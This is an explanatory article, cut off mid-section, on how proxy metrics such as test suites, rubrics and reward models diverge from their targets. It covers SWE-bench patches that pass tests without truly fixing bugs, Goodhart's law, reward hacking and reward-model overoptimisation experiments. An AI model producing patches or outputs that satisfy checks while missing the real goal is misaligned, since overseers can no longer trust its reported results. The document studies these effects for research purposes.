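# Measuring whether proxy metrics diverge from a fixed target

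## What it means for a metric to diverge from its target

A proxy metric is a score that people use in place of something harder to measure. Schools use exam marks in place of learning, and developers of AI coding systems count how often a system's code passes automated tests to estimate how many problems it solves. A proxy works as long as it rises and falls with its target. Research on proxy metrics tries to establish when the two diverge and by how much.

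A bug in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, is a small example. A user reported that creating the point (1, 2) with automatic evaluation switched off crashed SymPy with an error about imaginary coordinates, though the point had none. SymPy checks for such coordinates using a function that extracts the imaginary part of a number. With evaluation off, this function returns something that Python counts as true whatever the input, so the check always raised the error. SymPy's developers fixed the check by testing whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory, an AI coding tool, proposed a code change, or patch, that skips the check whenever evaluation is off. The patch stopped the crash and passed its tests, but it left the underlying fault in place, and with evaluation off SymPy now accepted points whose coordinates really are imaginary. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved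 Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, exposed the difference with one extra test, which tries to create a point with the imaginary unit as a coordinate. Only the developers' version correctly raises an error.

The original tests came from SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 reported problems from 12 Python projects. SWE-bench counts a problem as solved if the patch passes the test files that the developers changed along with their own fix. Wang and colleagues call any patch that passes these tests a "plausible patch", a term from research on automated program repair that doesn't imply the patch is correct.

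### Terms

In the SymPy case, the tests are the proxy and a correct repair is the target. In general, a proxy is a score used in place of a target that is difficult or impossible to measure directly. The target is the outcome or quality that, by a study's definition, the proxy should track. It is also called the objective, meaning the goal.

Nobody can measure the target directly, so a study needs a reference measure, an independent measurement that stands in for it. Wang and colleagues used extra tests and then inspected the code by hand. Other studies use expert review or a program that computes the right answer exactly.

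Proxies include validators, rubrics and benchmarks. A validator is an automated check that accepts or rejects an output, such as a test suite or an answer key. It is usually called a verifier when it supplies the reward in training. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria that a person or an AI model uses to grade an answer. For a medical question, it might award five points for telling the reader to seek urgent care and deduct three for a wrong dose. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a rule for scoring them. Koyejo points out in *Compass and certificate* that people also use the word for the public comparison of systems, and sometimes for the threshold at which someone makes a decision, so two people arguing about a benchmark may mean different things.

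The same instrument can be a proxy in one comparison and a reference measure in another. For example, a demanding test suite can serve as the reference measure for a weak one, but it is still a proxy for whether the software works.

### Three questions about a metric

People who complain that a metric has failed may mean that the proxy disagrees with the reference measure, that the reference measure doesn't capture the target, or that the target is the wrong one.

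Agreement is the easiest to study. Researchers score the same outputs both ways and compare the results.

Deciding whether the reference measure captures the target takes more judgement. A study that used the developers' own fix as its reference measure and counted every patch that behaves differently as wrong would overcount wrong patches. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches that had passed SWE-bench's tests but behaved differently from the developers' fix, and they were certain that 28.6% of these were incorrect. Because a problem report often leaves room for more than one reasonable repair, *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) holds that a difference from the reference fix still needs judging against what the report asked for.

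Whether a metric has diverged also depends on how precisely a study states its target. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers (the people who decide what goes into a software project) review 296 AI-written patches and give a main reason for each rejection. They rejected some patches because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, and others because of poor code quality, such as verbosity or ignoring the project's conventions. If a working patch passes the tests but is rejected for its style, the test result is an error when the target is code that maintainers would accept, but not when the target is code that fixes the fault.

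Whether the target is the right one is also a separate question. If the developers of SymPy decided that it should not check coordinates once a user has switched evaluation off, CodeStory's patch would look much better, but comparing the two patches further could not show whether that decision was wise.

Proxy assessment is checking whether a metric tracks a stated target, taking the target as given. It includes checking how well the proxy agrees with a reference measure and whether the reference measure is fit for use. Objective assessment is judging whether people ought to pursue the stated target. Construct validity, a term from psychological and educational measurement, is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the quality it is meant to represent.

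### Why both measurements are needed

A high proxy score alone is not enough to determine whether the proxy has diverged from its target. Suppose that 55% of a system's answers pass. The share of answers that are right could be anywhere from none, if every pass is a mistake and every rejection is deserved, to all, if every pass is deserved and every rejection is a mistake. A rise from 55% to 65% is no easier to interpret.

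*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies of evaluation and safety in language models, defines divergence as a proxy improving while an independently measured target stagnates, worsens or "remains uncertain", so a claim of divergence requires measuring both. Including the uncertain case seems too generous, because we can't tell whether the proxy diverged from the target if we don't know how the target changed.

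The reference measure needs to be independent of the proxy, because if they share errors, they will agree even where both are wrong. For example, if one AI model grades the answers and also supplies the reference verdicts, a bias towards long answers raises both scores, and comparing them doesn't reveal the bias. An unreliable reference measure can instead make a good proxy look bad.

### A worked example

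Suppose system A gives 200 answers. The proxy passes 110 of them, and 70 of those 110 are right by the reference measure. The proxy also rejects 10 right answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy passes | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Proxy rejects | 10 | 80 | 90 |
| Total | 80 | 120 | 200 |

The 40 wrong answers that passed are false passes, which are outputs that the proxy accepts and the reference measure rejects. The 10 right answers that did not pass are false fails. System A scores 55% on the proxy (110 out of 200) and 40% on the target (80 out of 200). The level gap, the average proxy score minus the average reference score on the same outputs, is 15 percentage points.

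False passes make up 36% of the passes (40 of 110) but 20% of all answers (40 of 200), so a reported error rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. When Wang and colleagues ran all the developers' tests instead of only the selected files, 7.8% of the patches that had passed failed, which lowered the share of problems solved by 4.5 percentage points.

Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, gives the relation between the level gap and the two kinds of error:

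share passing − share right = share of false passes − share of false fails

Right answers that pass add equally to both scores, so the level gap depends only on the errors. For system A, the 20% of answers that were wrong but passed, minus the 5% that were right but failed, gives the 15 points. Because the gap is a net figure, errors in opposite directions can offset each other. If the proxy had wrongly rejected 40 right answers instead of 10, system A would have scored 55% on both measures. The gap would be zero, even though 80 of the 200 answers were misjudged. False fails on this scale could plausibly occur in software. OpenAI has observed that tests taken from real projects can be overly strict because they were written to check one particular change, which other valid solutions may not match.

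System B scores 60% on the proxy and 35% on the target. Its level gap is 25 points, so at least a quarter of its answers must be false passes. B scores five points higher than A on the proxy but five points lower on the target, so someone who chose between them by the proxy would pick the worse system.

The proxy ranked the two systems incorrectly because B's gap was 10 points larger than A's, while B's lead on the proxy was only five points. The order reverses only when the leading system's gap exceeds the other's by more than its lead. If the gap is the same for every system, the ranking stays correct, because the proxy adds the same amount to each score. Had B scored 45% on the target, its gap would have been 15 points, the same as A's, and the proxy would have overstated both scores but ranked the systems correctly.

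The gap between a metric and its target is sometimes nearly constant. Koyejo cites a 2019 study in which Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a standard image recognition benchmark. Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new images, but their ranking barely changed. Developers could still use the old benchmark to choose the better of two models, though it would have misled anyone who needed to know how often a model would be right. Koyejo cautions against generalizing too far from this example, because the new images were a fresh and harder sample from the same task. The ranking can also be wrong if some developers train specifically for a benchmark and others do not.

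All of these comparisons need the two scores to share a scale, as the percentage of tests passed and the percentage of patches judged correct do. When subtraction isn't possible, as with a rubric score out of 50 and a patient's recovery time, Ulurmak and Kurban recommend comparing rankings or changes over time.

### Choosing between outputs

Proxies also serve to choose among several outputs of one system, and there the relevant quantity is the selection error: the probability that the proxy prefers the worse of two outputs that differ on the target. System A's answers show how to compute it. Pairing each of the 80 right answers with each of the 120 wrong ones gives 9,600 pairs. The proxy prefers the wrong answer when it rejects the right one and passes the wrong one, which happens in 10 × 40 = 400 pairs, or 4.2%. It prefers the right answer in 70 × 80 = 5,600 pairs. In the remaining 3,600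 pairs both answers pass or both fail, and the proxy gives no guidance. If a coin toss settles those ties, the selection error rises to 22.9%. (In practice the two outputs would normally answer the same task, and a study would form its pairs accordingly.)

Selection error and level gap can vary separately. A grader that adds 15 points to every answer has a level gap of 15 and makes no selection errors.

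Overoptimisation is the stage of training or selection at which the proxy score still rises while the target score falls. Suppose A and B are the same system before and after a further round of training in which the tests supplied the reward. If the proxy score rises from 55% to 60% and the target score falls from 40% to 35%, this is overoptimisation. If A and B are unrelated systems from different companies, the same figures show a ranking error but not the effect of training. To attribute the fall to optimisation, researchers have to vary the amount of training or selection and hold everything else as constant as they can.

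### Sound tests and Goodhart's law

A test is sound if every output that passes it meets the target. Sunehag pairs soundness with completeness, which means that every output that meets the target passes. The proxy score, which is the share of outputs that pass, is a lower bound on the share that meet the target if the test is sound, and an upper bound if it is complete.

Most software test suites are not sound, meaning that an incorrect program can pass them. Sunehag gives the example of a lookup program. If the tests check a function on a limited number of inputs, a program that stores the correct outputs for those inputs and returns wrong outputs elsewhere will pass every test. A correct program will also pass, so the test suite is complete but not sound.

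Most coding systems can get a wrong program past the tests without resorting to a lookup table. *SWE-ABS* (2026) describes another case from SymPy, whose permutation class referred to itself by name when creating new objects, so subclasses could produce ordinary permutations instead of instances of the subclass. An AI agent's patch changed the main constructor but not the underlying methods. It passed the original tests, which covered the common constructors, but failed when the researchers added tests for subclasses.

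A long run of correct passes does not show that a test is sound, because it may wrongly pass the next output, but a single false pass shows that it is unsound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore treats a passing patch as a hypothesis about correctness, and considers a test suite stronger if it can detect more of the plausible ways a patch could be wrong. The same asymmetry affects published rankings. *Decided or Open?* (2026) notes that a leaderboard that counts every unrefuted patch as a success reports the highest score the evidence allows, and that further valid refutations can only lower it.

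An unsound test does more damage when people or training procedures search for the easiest way to pass. If a lookup table takes less work to produce than a correct program, that search always ends with the lookup table. In Sunehag's formal version, the easiest passing outputs all miss the target exactly when passing the test takes less work than both passing it and meeting the target.

Sunehag relates this effect to Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in writing about monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once authorities rely on it for control. The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies his "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience" as the first paper to refer to the law. It appeared in 1976 in a volume that grew out of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. The anthropologist Strathern (1997) gave the law its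 familiar wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper about audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

"Target" in that sentence means the number people are trying to raise, which is the proxy in the vocabulary above. The law also describes a tendency without quantifying how much optimisation a measure can withstand before it fails, or how far the target then falls. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that stronger optimisation can also improve the target, so the direction of the effect needs to be estimated in each case.

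## What mathematics predicts about proxies under selection

Choosing outputs by a proxy can help or harm the target, depending largely on the proxy's errors. In the simplest mathematical model, each output's proxy score is its target score plus an error:

proxy = target + error

Suppose that target scores and the proxy's errors are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An output's target score then gives no information about the proxy's error on it.

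### Independent normal errors

If an output scores 3 on the proxy, its target score and its error add up to 3. Because both come from the same distribution, each contributes 1.5 on average. For any proxy score, the expected target score is half that score. If the variances differ, the fraction is the target's variance divided by the sum of the target and error variances. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives this ratio for the same model.

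Suppose someone generates 100 outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.508 on average. Proxy scores have variance 2, so the winner's expected proxy score is √2 × 2.508, or about 3.55. Its expected target score is half that, about 1.77, compared with 2.51 if the output had been chosen by target score. With 1,000 outputs, the winner's expected scores rise to 4.58 on the proxy and 2.29 on the target.

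The level gap is therefore zero without selection, 1.77 for the best of 100 and 2.29 for the best of 1,000. The target improves throughout, so a widening gap alone does not show overoptimisation.

Under this model, where the error is independent and normal, the expected target never falls, however hard one selects. The same is true for any independent error with a log-concave density (one whose logarithm never curves upwards), such as a uniform or exponential distribution. If a study measures a fall too large to be sampling noise, something other than these kinds of error must be responsible.

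People often state this result slightly too broadly, as holding for all light-tailed errors (those whose extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast). Suppose target scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a bug adds 10 points to the proxy scores of a random 1% of outputs. Outputs scoring above 0.9 on the proxy average 0.91 on the target. Only outputs with the bug score above 1, and they average 0.5. The error is bounded, so it has no tail, yet the average target score falls as the proxy cutoff rises from 0.9 to 1, and rises again only once the cutoff passes 10.

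### Heavy tails and dependent errors

Heavy-tailed errors produce extreme values more often. In a power-law distribution, for example, doubling the size of an error divides its frequency by a fixed factor, so very large errors never become negligible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyzed such errors when they are independent of a target between 0 and 1. As they selected for higher proxy scores, the expected target rose, then fell sharply, and finally returned to the average it had without selection, because extreme proxy scores almost always came from extreme errors, which carried no information about the target.

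By one estimate, with some heavy-tailed errors, even a proxy that has a 0.99 correlation with the target can become counterproductive if someone keeps less than the top 14% of candidates. To select the top 1% safely, the correlation would have to be about 0.99995. These figures don't apply to every heavy-tailed error. In one example where the target also followed a power law, the proxy became counterproductive only at a selection rate of about one in four million. When the target had the thicker tail, the proxy became an excellent guide among the top scorers.

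If a proxy's error is independent of the target, selecting on the proxy cannot push the expected target below its unselected average, no matter how heavy the error's tail is. This is because a better output is always at least as likely as a worse one to clear a given proxy threshold. So if the selected outputs are worse on average than unselected ones, the error must depend on the target.

Suppose 10% of outputs are excellent, with a target score of 3, and the proxy scores them exactly. The rest have a target score of 0 and a normally distributed proxy error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Unselected outputs average 0.3 on the target. Keeping those with a proxy score of at least 3 raises the average to 1.87, but keeping only those above 3 lowers it to 0, because the only outputs left are poor ones that the proxy overrates by more than 3. The errors are light-tailed and average zero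 at every level of quality, but they are larger for poor outputs. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the target can fall without limit if the worst outputs have the heaviest-tailed errors.

Selection doesn't always lower the target when the target and the error are dependent. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the two to be correlated while remaining jointly normal. If a is the target's variance, b the error's variance and c their covariance, the expected target rises by (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for each one-point increase in the proxy. They assume that a is larger than b, which keeps this slope positive. With a large enough error variance and a negative enough covariance, the slope would be negative, but the proxy would then be negatively correlated with the target even before selection. Because the slope is constant when scores are jointly normal,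 the expected target can't first rise and then fall as the proxy increases. In their heavy-tailed example, where large errors tend to accompany poor outputs, selection drives the target to its minimum.

The shape of the errors also matters when training replaces selection. Developers often train language models against a reward model, a model that predicts human preferences. They limit the damage from its errors by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original one. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that with heavy-tailed error, some models can earn arbitrarily high reward under such a penalty while being no better on the target than the original. With light-tailed, independent error, loosening the penalty can raise the target without limit. The reward models tested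 in the paper were consistent with light tails, but the light-tailed result also requires independence, and the paper cautions that weaker assumptions that seem sufficient often are not.

### Best-of-n sampling as a measuring tool

Best-of-n sampling generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. OpenAI uses it to study how selection affects the target, since researchers can vary n without retraining anything. One pool of N outputs, each scored on both the proxy and the target, can be reused for every n, which is more efficient than repeating the procedure from scratch each time.

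The method considers every possible group of n outputs from the pool. Rank the outputs by proxy score from 1 (worst) to N (best). The output ranked k wins a group only if the other n − 1 members all rank below it. Writing C(N, n) for the number of ways to choose n items from N, this gives:

expected target for best-of-n = sum over k of [C(k − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)] × target score of the output ranked k

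With a pool of four outputs, the weights are as follows.

| Proxy rank | Target score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated target | | 4.00 | 5.17 | 5.25 | 5.00 |

The last estimate uses only a single output, so the drop from 5.25 to 5.00 is very weak evidence of a fall. For a reliable estimate, the pool should be much larger than the largest n of interest.

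Researchers also need a scale for the amount of selection, and KL divergence provides one. Place each output at its proxy percentile u, from 0 to 1. Best-of-n sampling multiplies the probability of an output at u by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor among the winners, and since log u averages −1/n among them, the result is:

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n

The divergence is in nats when the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0.64 nats for best-of-4 sampling and 3.17 for best-of-64. The formula is exact only if no outputs tie on the proxy. If the proxy is a pass/fail test that half of all outputs pass, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, for any n, because all passing outputs get the same score.

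Divergence grows slowly with n, so best-of-n suits studies of fairly light selection. In OpenAI's summarisation work, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the target began to fall, and best-of-n would need n of about 60,000 to reach the same divergence. OpenAI also cautions that equal divergence under different methods can affect the target differently.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

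The algebra describes the errors but does not explain what causes them. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, which often occur together.

In the normal model, selecting for a high proxy score also selects for a favourable error, an effect called regressional Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best player. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact proxy. Someone who knows the variances can correct the exaggerated score, by halving it in the normal-model example above, but this does not change which output is selected.

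Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches a region where the usual relation between proxy and target no longer holds. For example, an anemometer may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a relation between measured wind speed and damage that was estimated in ordinary weather fails in a storm. This is harder to anticipate than the regressional effect because data from ordinary conditions may show no sign of it.

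In causal Goodhart, someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, in a way that breaks its link to the target. For example, a teacher who alters test scores raises them without improving learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a version that can occur when selecting among AI-written answers. If informative answers tend to be both longer and better, a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores can then yield longer answers that are no better.

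Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant retell, as possibly apocryphal, a story in which British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes this effect as unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and cautions that its results might not hold for more capable models.

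### When a proxy can never mislead

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) studied when an imperfect proxy is still safe to optimise in reinforcement learning, where a system chooses actions to earn reward. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses, and it may involve chance. They call a proxy and a target hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected target reward. Otherwise the pair is unhackable.

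Suppose a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point on the target. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms, but lower on the target. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the target never rank two fixed sets of rooms in opposite orders, but they can do so for policies that choose rooms at random. For example, switching from a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time to one that always cleans only the attic raises the proxy from 0.5 to 1 and lowers the target from 1.5 to 1.

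The general theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, where reward depends only on the current state and action. It excludes targets that value every policy equally, and it requires the set of available policies to contain an open set, which means roughly that the set includes some policy along with every small adjustment to its action probabilities. Under these conditions, an unhackable proxy must either rank all the available policies exactly as the target does or give them all the same score. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two such functions that differ in direction will rank some pair of nearby policies in opposite orders.

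If the system is restricted to a finite list of policies, at least two of which behave differently, there is always an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the target. Restricting attention to policies whose proxy scores are close to the best does not help, because that set also contains an open set.

The result shows that harmful changes exist, but not that training will find them. The definition counts even a tiny reversal. It also counts policies with a low proxy score and a high target score, which an optimiser may never encounter. For example, Skalse and colleagues remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change.

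*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition of reward hacking that is closer to practice. Reward hacking occurs when a proxy correlates with the target under some base policy, but optimising the proxy gives a worse target score than the base policy had. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this definition and notes that it is less strict. If training raises the target score from 20 to 60 and then lowers it to 40, overoptimisation has occurred, but this would not count as reward hacking because the final policy still beats the base policy.

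### Why the target can rise and then fall

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the rise and fall geometrically, without any random error in the proxy. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the target each correspond to a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward on either one depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

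If the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving straight along the proxy's direction also raises the target. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope and turns to follow it. The new direction still raises the proxy, but it may lower the target.

A two-variable example shows how optimizing a proxy can first raise the target and then lower it. Let x be the useful content of an answer and y its padding, with x between 0 and 1 and y between 0 and 3. The target is 2x − y and the proxy is 2x + y. Steepest ascent on the proxy, starting from x = 0 and y = 0, adds one unit of padding for every two of content. At x = 1 and y = 0.5, the proxy has reached 2.5 and the target 1.5. Content can't increase further, so the only way to raise the proxy is to add padding, which lowers the target. At y = 3, the proxy reaches 5 and the target has fallen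 to −1.

Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small artificial environments, including grids, trees and randomly generated decision problems. They generated pairs of reward functions, varied the distance between them and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. The target reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3% of the experiments. That figure includes drops of any size and depends on how they generated the rewards, so it doesn't estimate the rate in commercial AI systems.

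The geometry also suggests a rule for when to stop optimizing the proxy. Given an upper limit on the angle between proxy and target, the rule stops optimization once the proxy's gain per unit of distance is too small to rule out a fall in the target. In the paper's experiments, this prevented every drop in the target but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. If the real angle exceeds the assumed limit, the rule no longer guarantees that the target won't fall.

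### Why equally accurate reward models can give different outcomes

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it puts in the right order. In the normal model with equal variances, accuracy is 75% and determines how much of the proxy's gain is real. Outside that model, the real gain also depends on where the reward model makes its mistakes.

Suppose a grader orders 100 answers perfectly except that it places the worst one first. It misorders 99 of the 4,950 pairs, so its pairwise accuracy is 98%, but its highest-scoring answer is the worst one. A grader whose 99 misordered pairs are all among the 15 worst answers has the same accuracy, and its highest-scoring answer is the best one.

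Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models after flipping different shares of the preference labels, then used each in turn as the target, with the other nine as proxies. A proxy's accuracy predicted how well a language model optimised against it would do on the target, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n sampling and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy led to quite different results. The target score hardly fell under any proxy with one reward model as the target, while with another it fell noticeably under nearly all of them. Testing with five answers per question instead of two improved the predictions slightly. Because the targets were reward models, the experiment isolates the effect of optimisation but doesn't measure agreement with people.

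A proxy that correlates almost perfectly with the target before selection can still diverge from it under selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared normal, exponential and power-law errors, each with a spread 1/256 that of the target, which corresponds to a correlation above 0.9999 before selection. Under selection, the target kept rising with normal errors, levelled off with exponential errors, and fell back to its starting average with power-law errors. To tell which case applies, researchers need to know the errors among the outputs that selection will reach, but a validation sample of a few hundred will usually miss an output that appears once in 10,000 draws. Theory can therefore predict the shape of the curve under stated assumptions, but researchers have to measure the target on the selected outputs to find out how far a particular proxy has diverged.

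## Experiments in which researchers set the target themselves

Researchers can avoid the effort of measuring a real target by choosing one that a computer can calculate for every output. The fixed target can be a formula, a program or a large AI model, and the proxy is a degraded copy of it. The researchers train or select using only the proxy's scores, but they also record the target's scores to see when the two diverge and by how much. A control run trained directly on the target shows what the same amount of training achieves without the proxy's errors.

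### A gold model in place of human judges

Gao, Schulman and Hilton set the pattern for these experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking small changes in human preference over many stages of optimisation would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the target instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The proxies were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, trained to predict these labels.

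The researchers then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model. They set the original model's average gold score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised model and the original. Two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

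In both, α governs the gain from optimisation and β governs how quickly that gain erodes. Their values depend on the method and on the proxy. (The second formula cannot hold very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.)

If α = 1 and β = 0.2 in best-of-n, the gold score is d − 0.2d². It peaks when 1 − 0.4d = 0, at d = 2.5, where it equals 2.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.25. The divergence at that point is 2.5², or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers. At d = 5 the gold score is back to zero, so the chosen answers are no better on average than unselected ones.

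The reinforcement learning formula peaks where log d = α/β − 1 and then declines more gently than the best-of-n formula. At twice that value of d, the gold score is still 61% of its maximum, whatever the coefficients, while the best-of-n formula has returned to zero at twice its own peak's d. Reinforcement learning also needed far more divergence to reach its peak. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

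The researchers found the formulas by trying several, so a good fit to the same data would be weak evidence. The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger, because they chose it using values of n up to 1,000 and it also fit a new experiment with n up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

Larger proxies and more training labels led to higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons did little better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters improved less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence worked like stopping early and didn't raise the gold score reached at a given divergence, although the researchers suspect this result depends on their training settings.

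Independent normal errors alone cannot explain the measured fall, and the experiment does not identify what other kind of error was responsible.

### How the peak depends on the amount of data

Gao and colleagues varied the number of labels but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They base it on new theory and a new experiment of the same design, not on a refit of the original data.

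Their theory treats the gold scores of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose a developer has M labelled comparisons and allows a KL divergence of at most K. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any one prompt, the average gain in gold score cannot exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The ceiling depends on the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation cannot raise the ceiling, because the labels contain no more information about which answers are good. With σ = 1, p = 0.01 and M = 10,000 comparisons, the ceiling is 3.26 for any K above 5.3. A hundred times as many comparisons would raise it to at most 4.45.

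To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks and a line in log M explained 99.0%, and a test found no significant difference between the two fits. Lines in √M and M fitted much worse. With the larger proxies and noise-free labels, the test favoured √(log M). The evidence is therefore stronger for steeply diminishing returns from more comparisons than for the exact formula.

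The main change for developers is that the safe optimisation budget, measured in nats, should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons rather than stay fixed. But the theoretical ceiling levels off without falling, so it does not explain why the gold score declines after its peak.

### A target that a program computes exactly

A gold reward model is a neural network, and nobody can fully specify what it rewards. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) replaced the gold model with a program. They used access policies, which are lists of rules that allow or block an AI agent's requests to use a tool, such as sending an email. Ten features describe each request, including the tool, the user's role and whether the content includes personal data. These features combine into 124,416 possible contexts, few enough to compute the policy's decision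 in every one.

The language model had to explain a given decision in two to four sentences. The target was how accurately the explanation identified the features that determined the decision. A set of features is sufficient if their values determine the decision, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Precision is the share of the cited features that belong to some minimal sufficient set. Recall is the share of a minimal sufficient set that the explanation cites, calculated for the set where that share is largest. The target score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, with deductions for excessive length and for misstating the decision.

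Suppose a policy blocks a request because of three features. An explanation that cites only those three features gets a score of 1. One that also cites five irrelevant features has a precision of 3/8 and a recall of 1, so its score is 2 × 0.375 × 1 / 1.375, or about 0.55.

The researchers built seven kinds of degraded verifier, each with a fault that real verifiers often have. The table lists them with the results of an audit before training and the target scores after training. Every run started from a target score of 0.731. Two figures in the last column come from two runs with different random seeds.

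| Verifier | What it scores | Selection error | Level gap | Target after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (control) | The target | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Outcome only | Whether the explanation states the right decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 |
| Sufficiency | How far the cited features fix the decision | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Recall, ignoring precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 |
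| Noise, 5% | The target, after random errors in reading each feature | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 |
| Noise, 15% | As above | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | As above | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | The target, with similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Outdated policy | The target for a policy that lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 |
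| AI judge | The target, with an AI model identifying the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 |

### Auditing a verifier before training

For the audit, which needs no trained model, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote six kinds of explanation for each of 60 contexts: one correct, one citing half the relevant features, one citing every feature, one giving only the decision, one giving the wrong decision and one citing only irrelevant features. Because they wrote the explanations themselves, they knew each one's target score. They then computed each verifier's selection error, counting a tie as half an error.

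On the first policy they audited, the outcome-only verifier had a selection error of 0.504, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations usually state the same correct decision. The sufficiency verifier had a selection error of 0.208. It gives padded explanations the maximum score because citing every feature always determines the decision. A second audit, on the policies used for training, covered all seven kinds of verifier and found similar errors, shown in the table.

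Selection error can be small even when a verifier relies on many wrong facts. Deleting one rule from the first policy changed the decision in 10.1% of all contexts but produced a selection error of only 0.042.

### Four patterns in training

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter language model for 150 steps against each verifier. At every step, they sampled eight explanations of the same decision and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. They measured the final scores on 96 contexts from four policies kept out of training.

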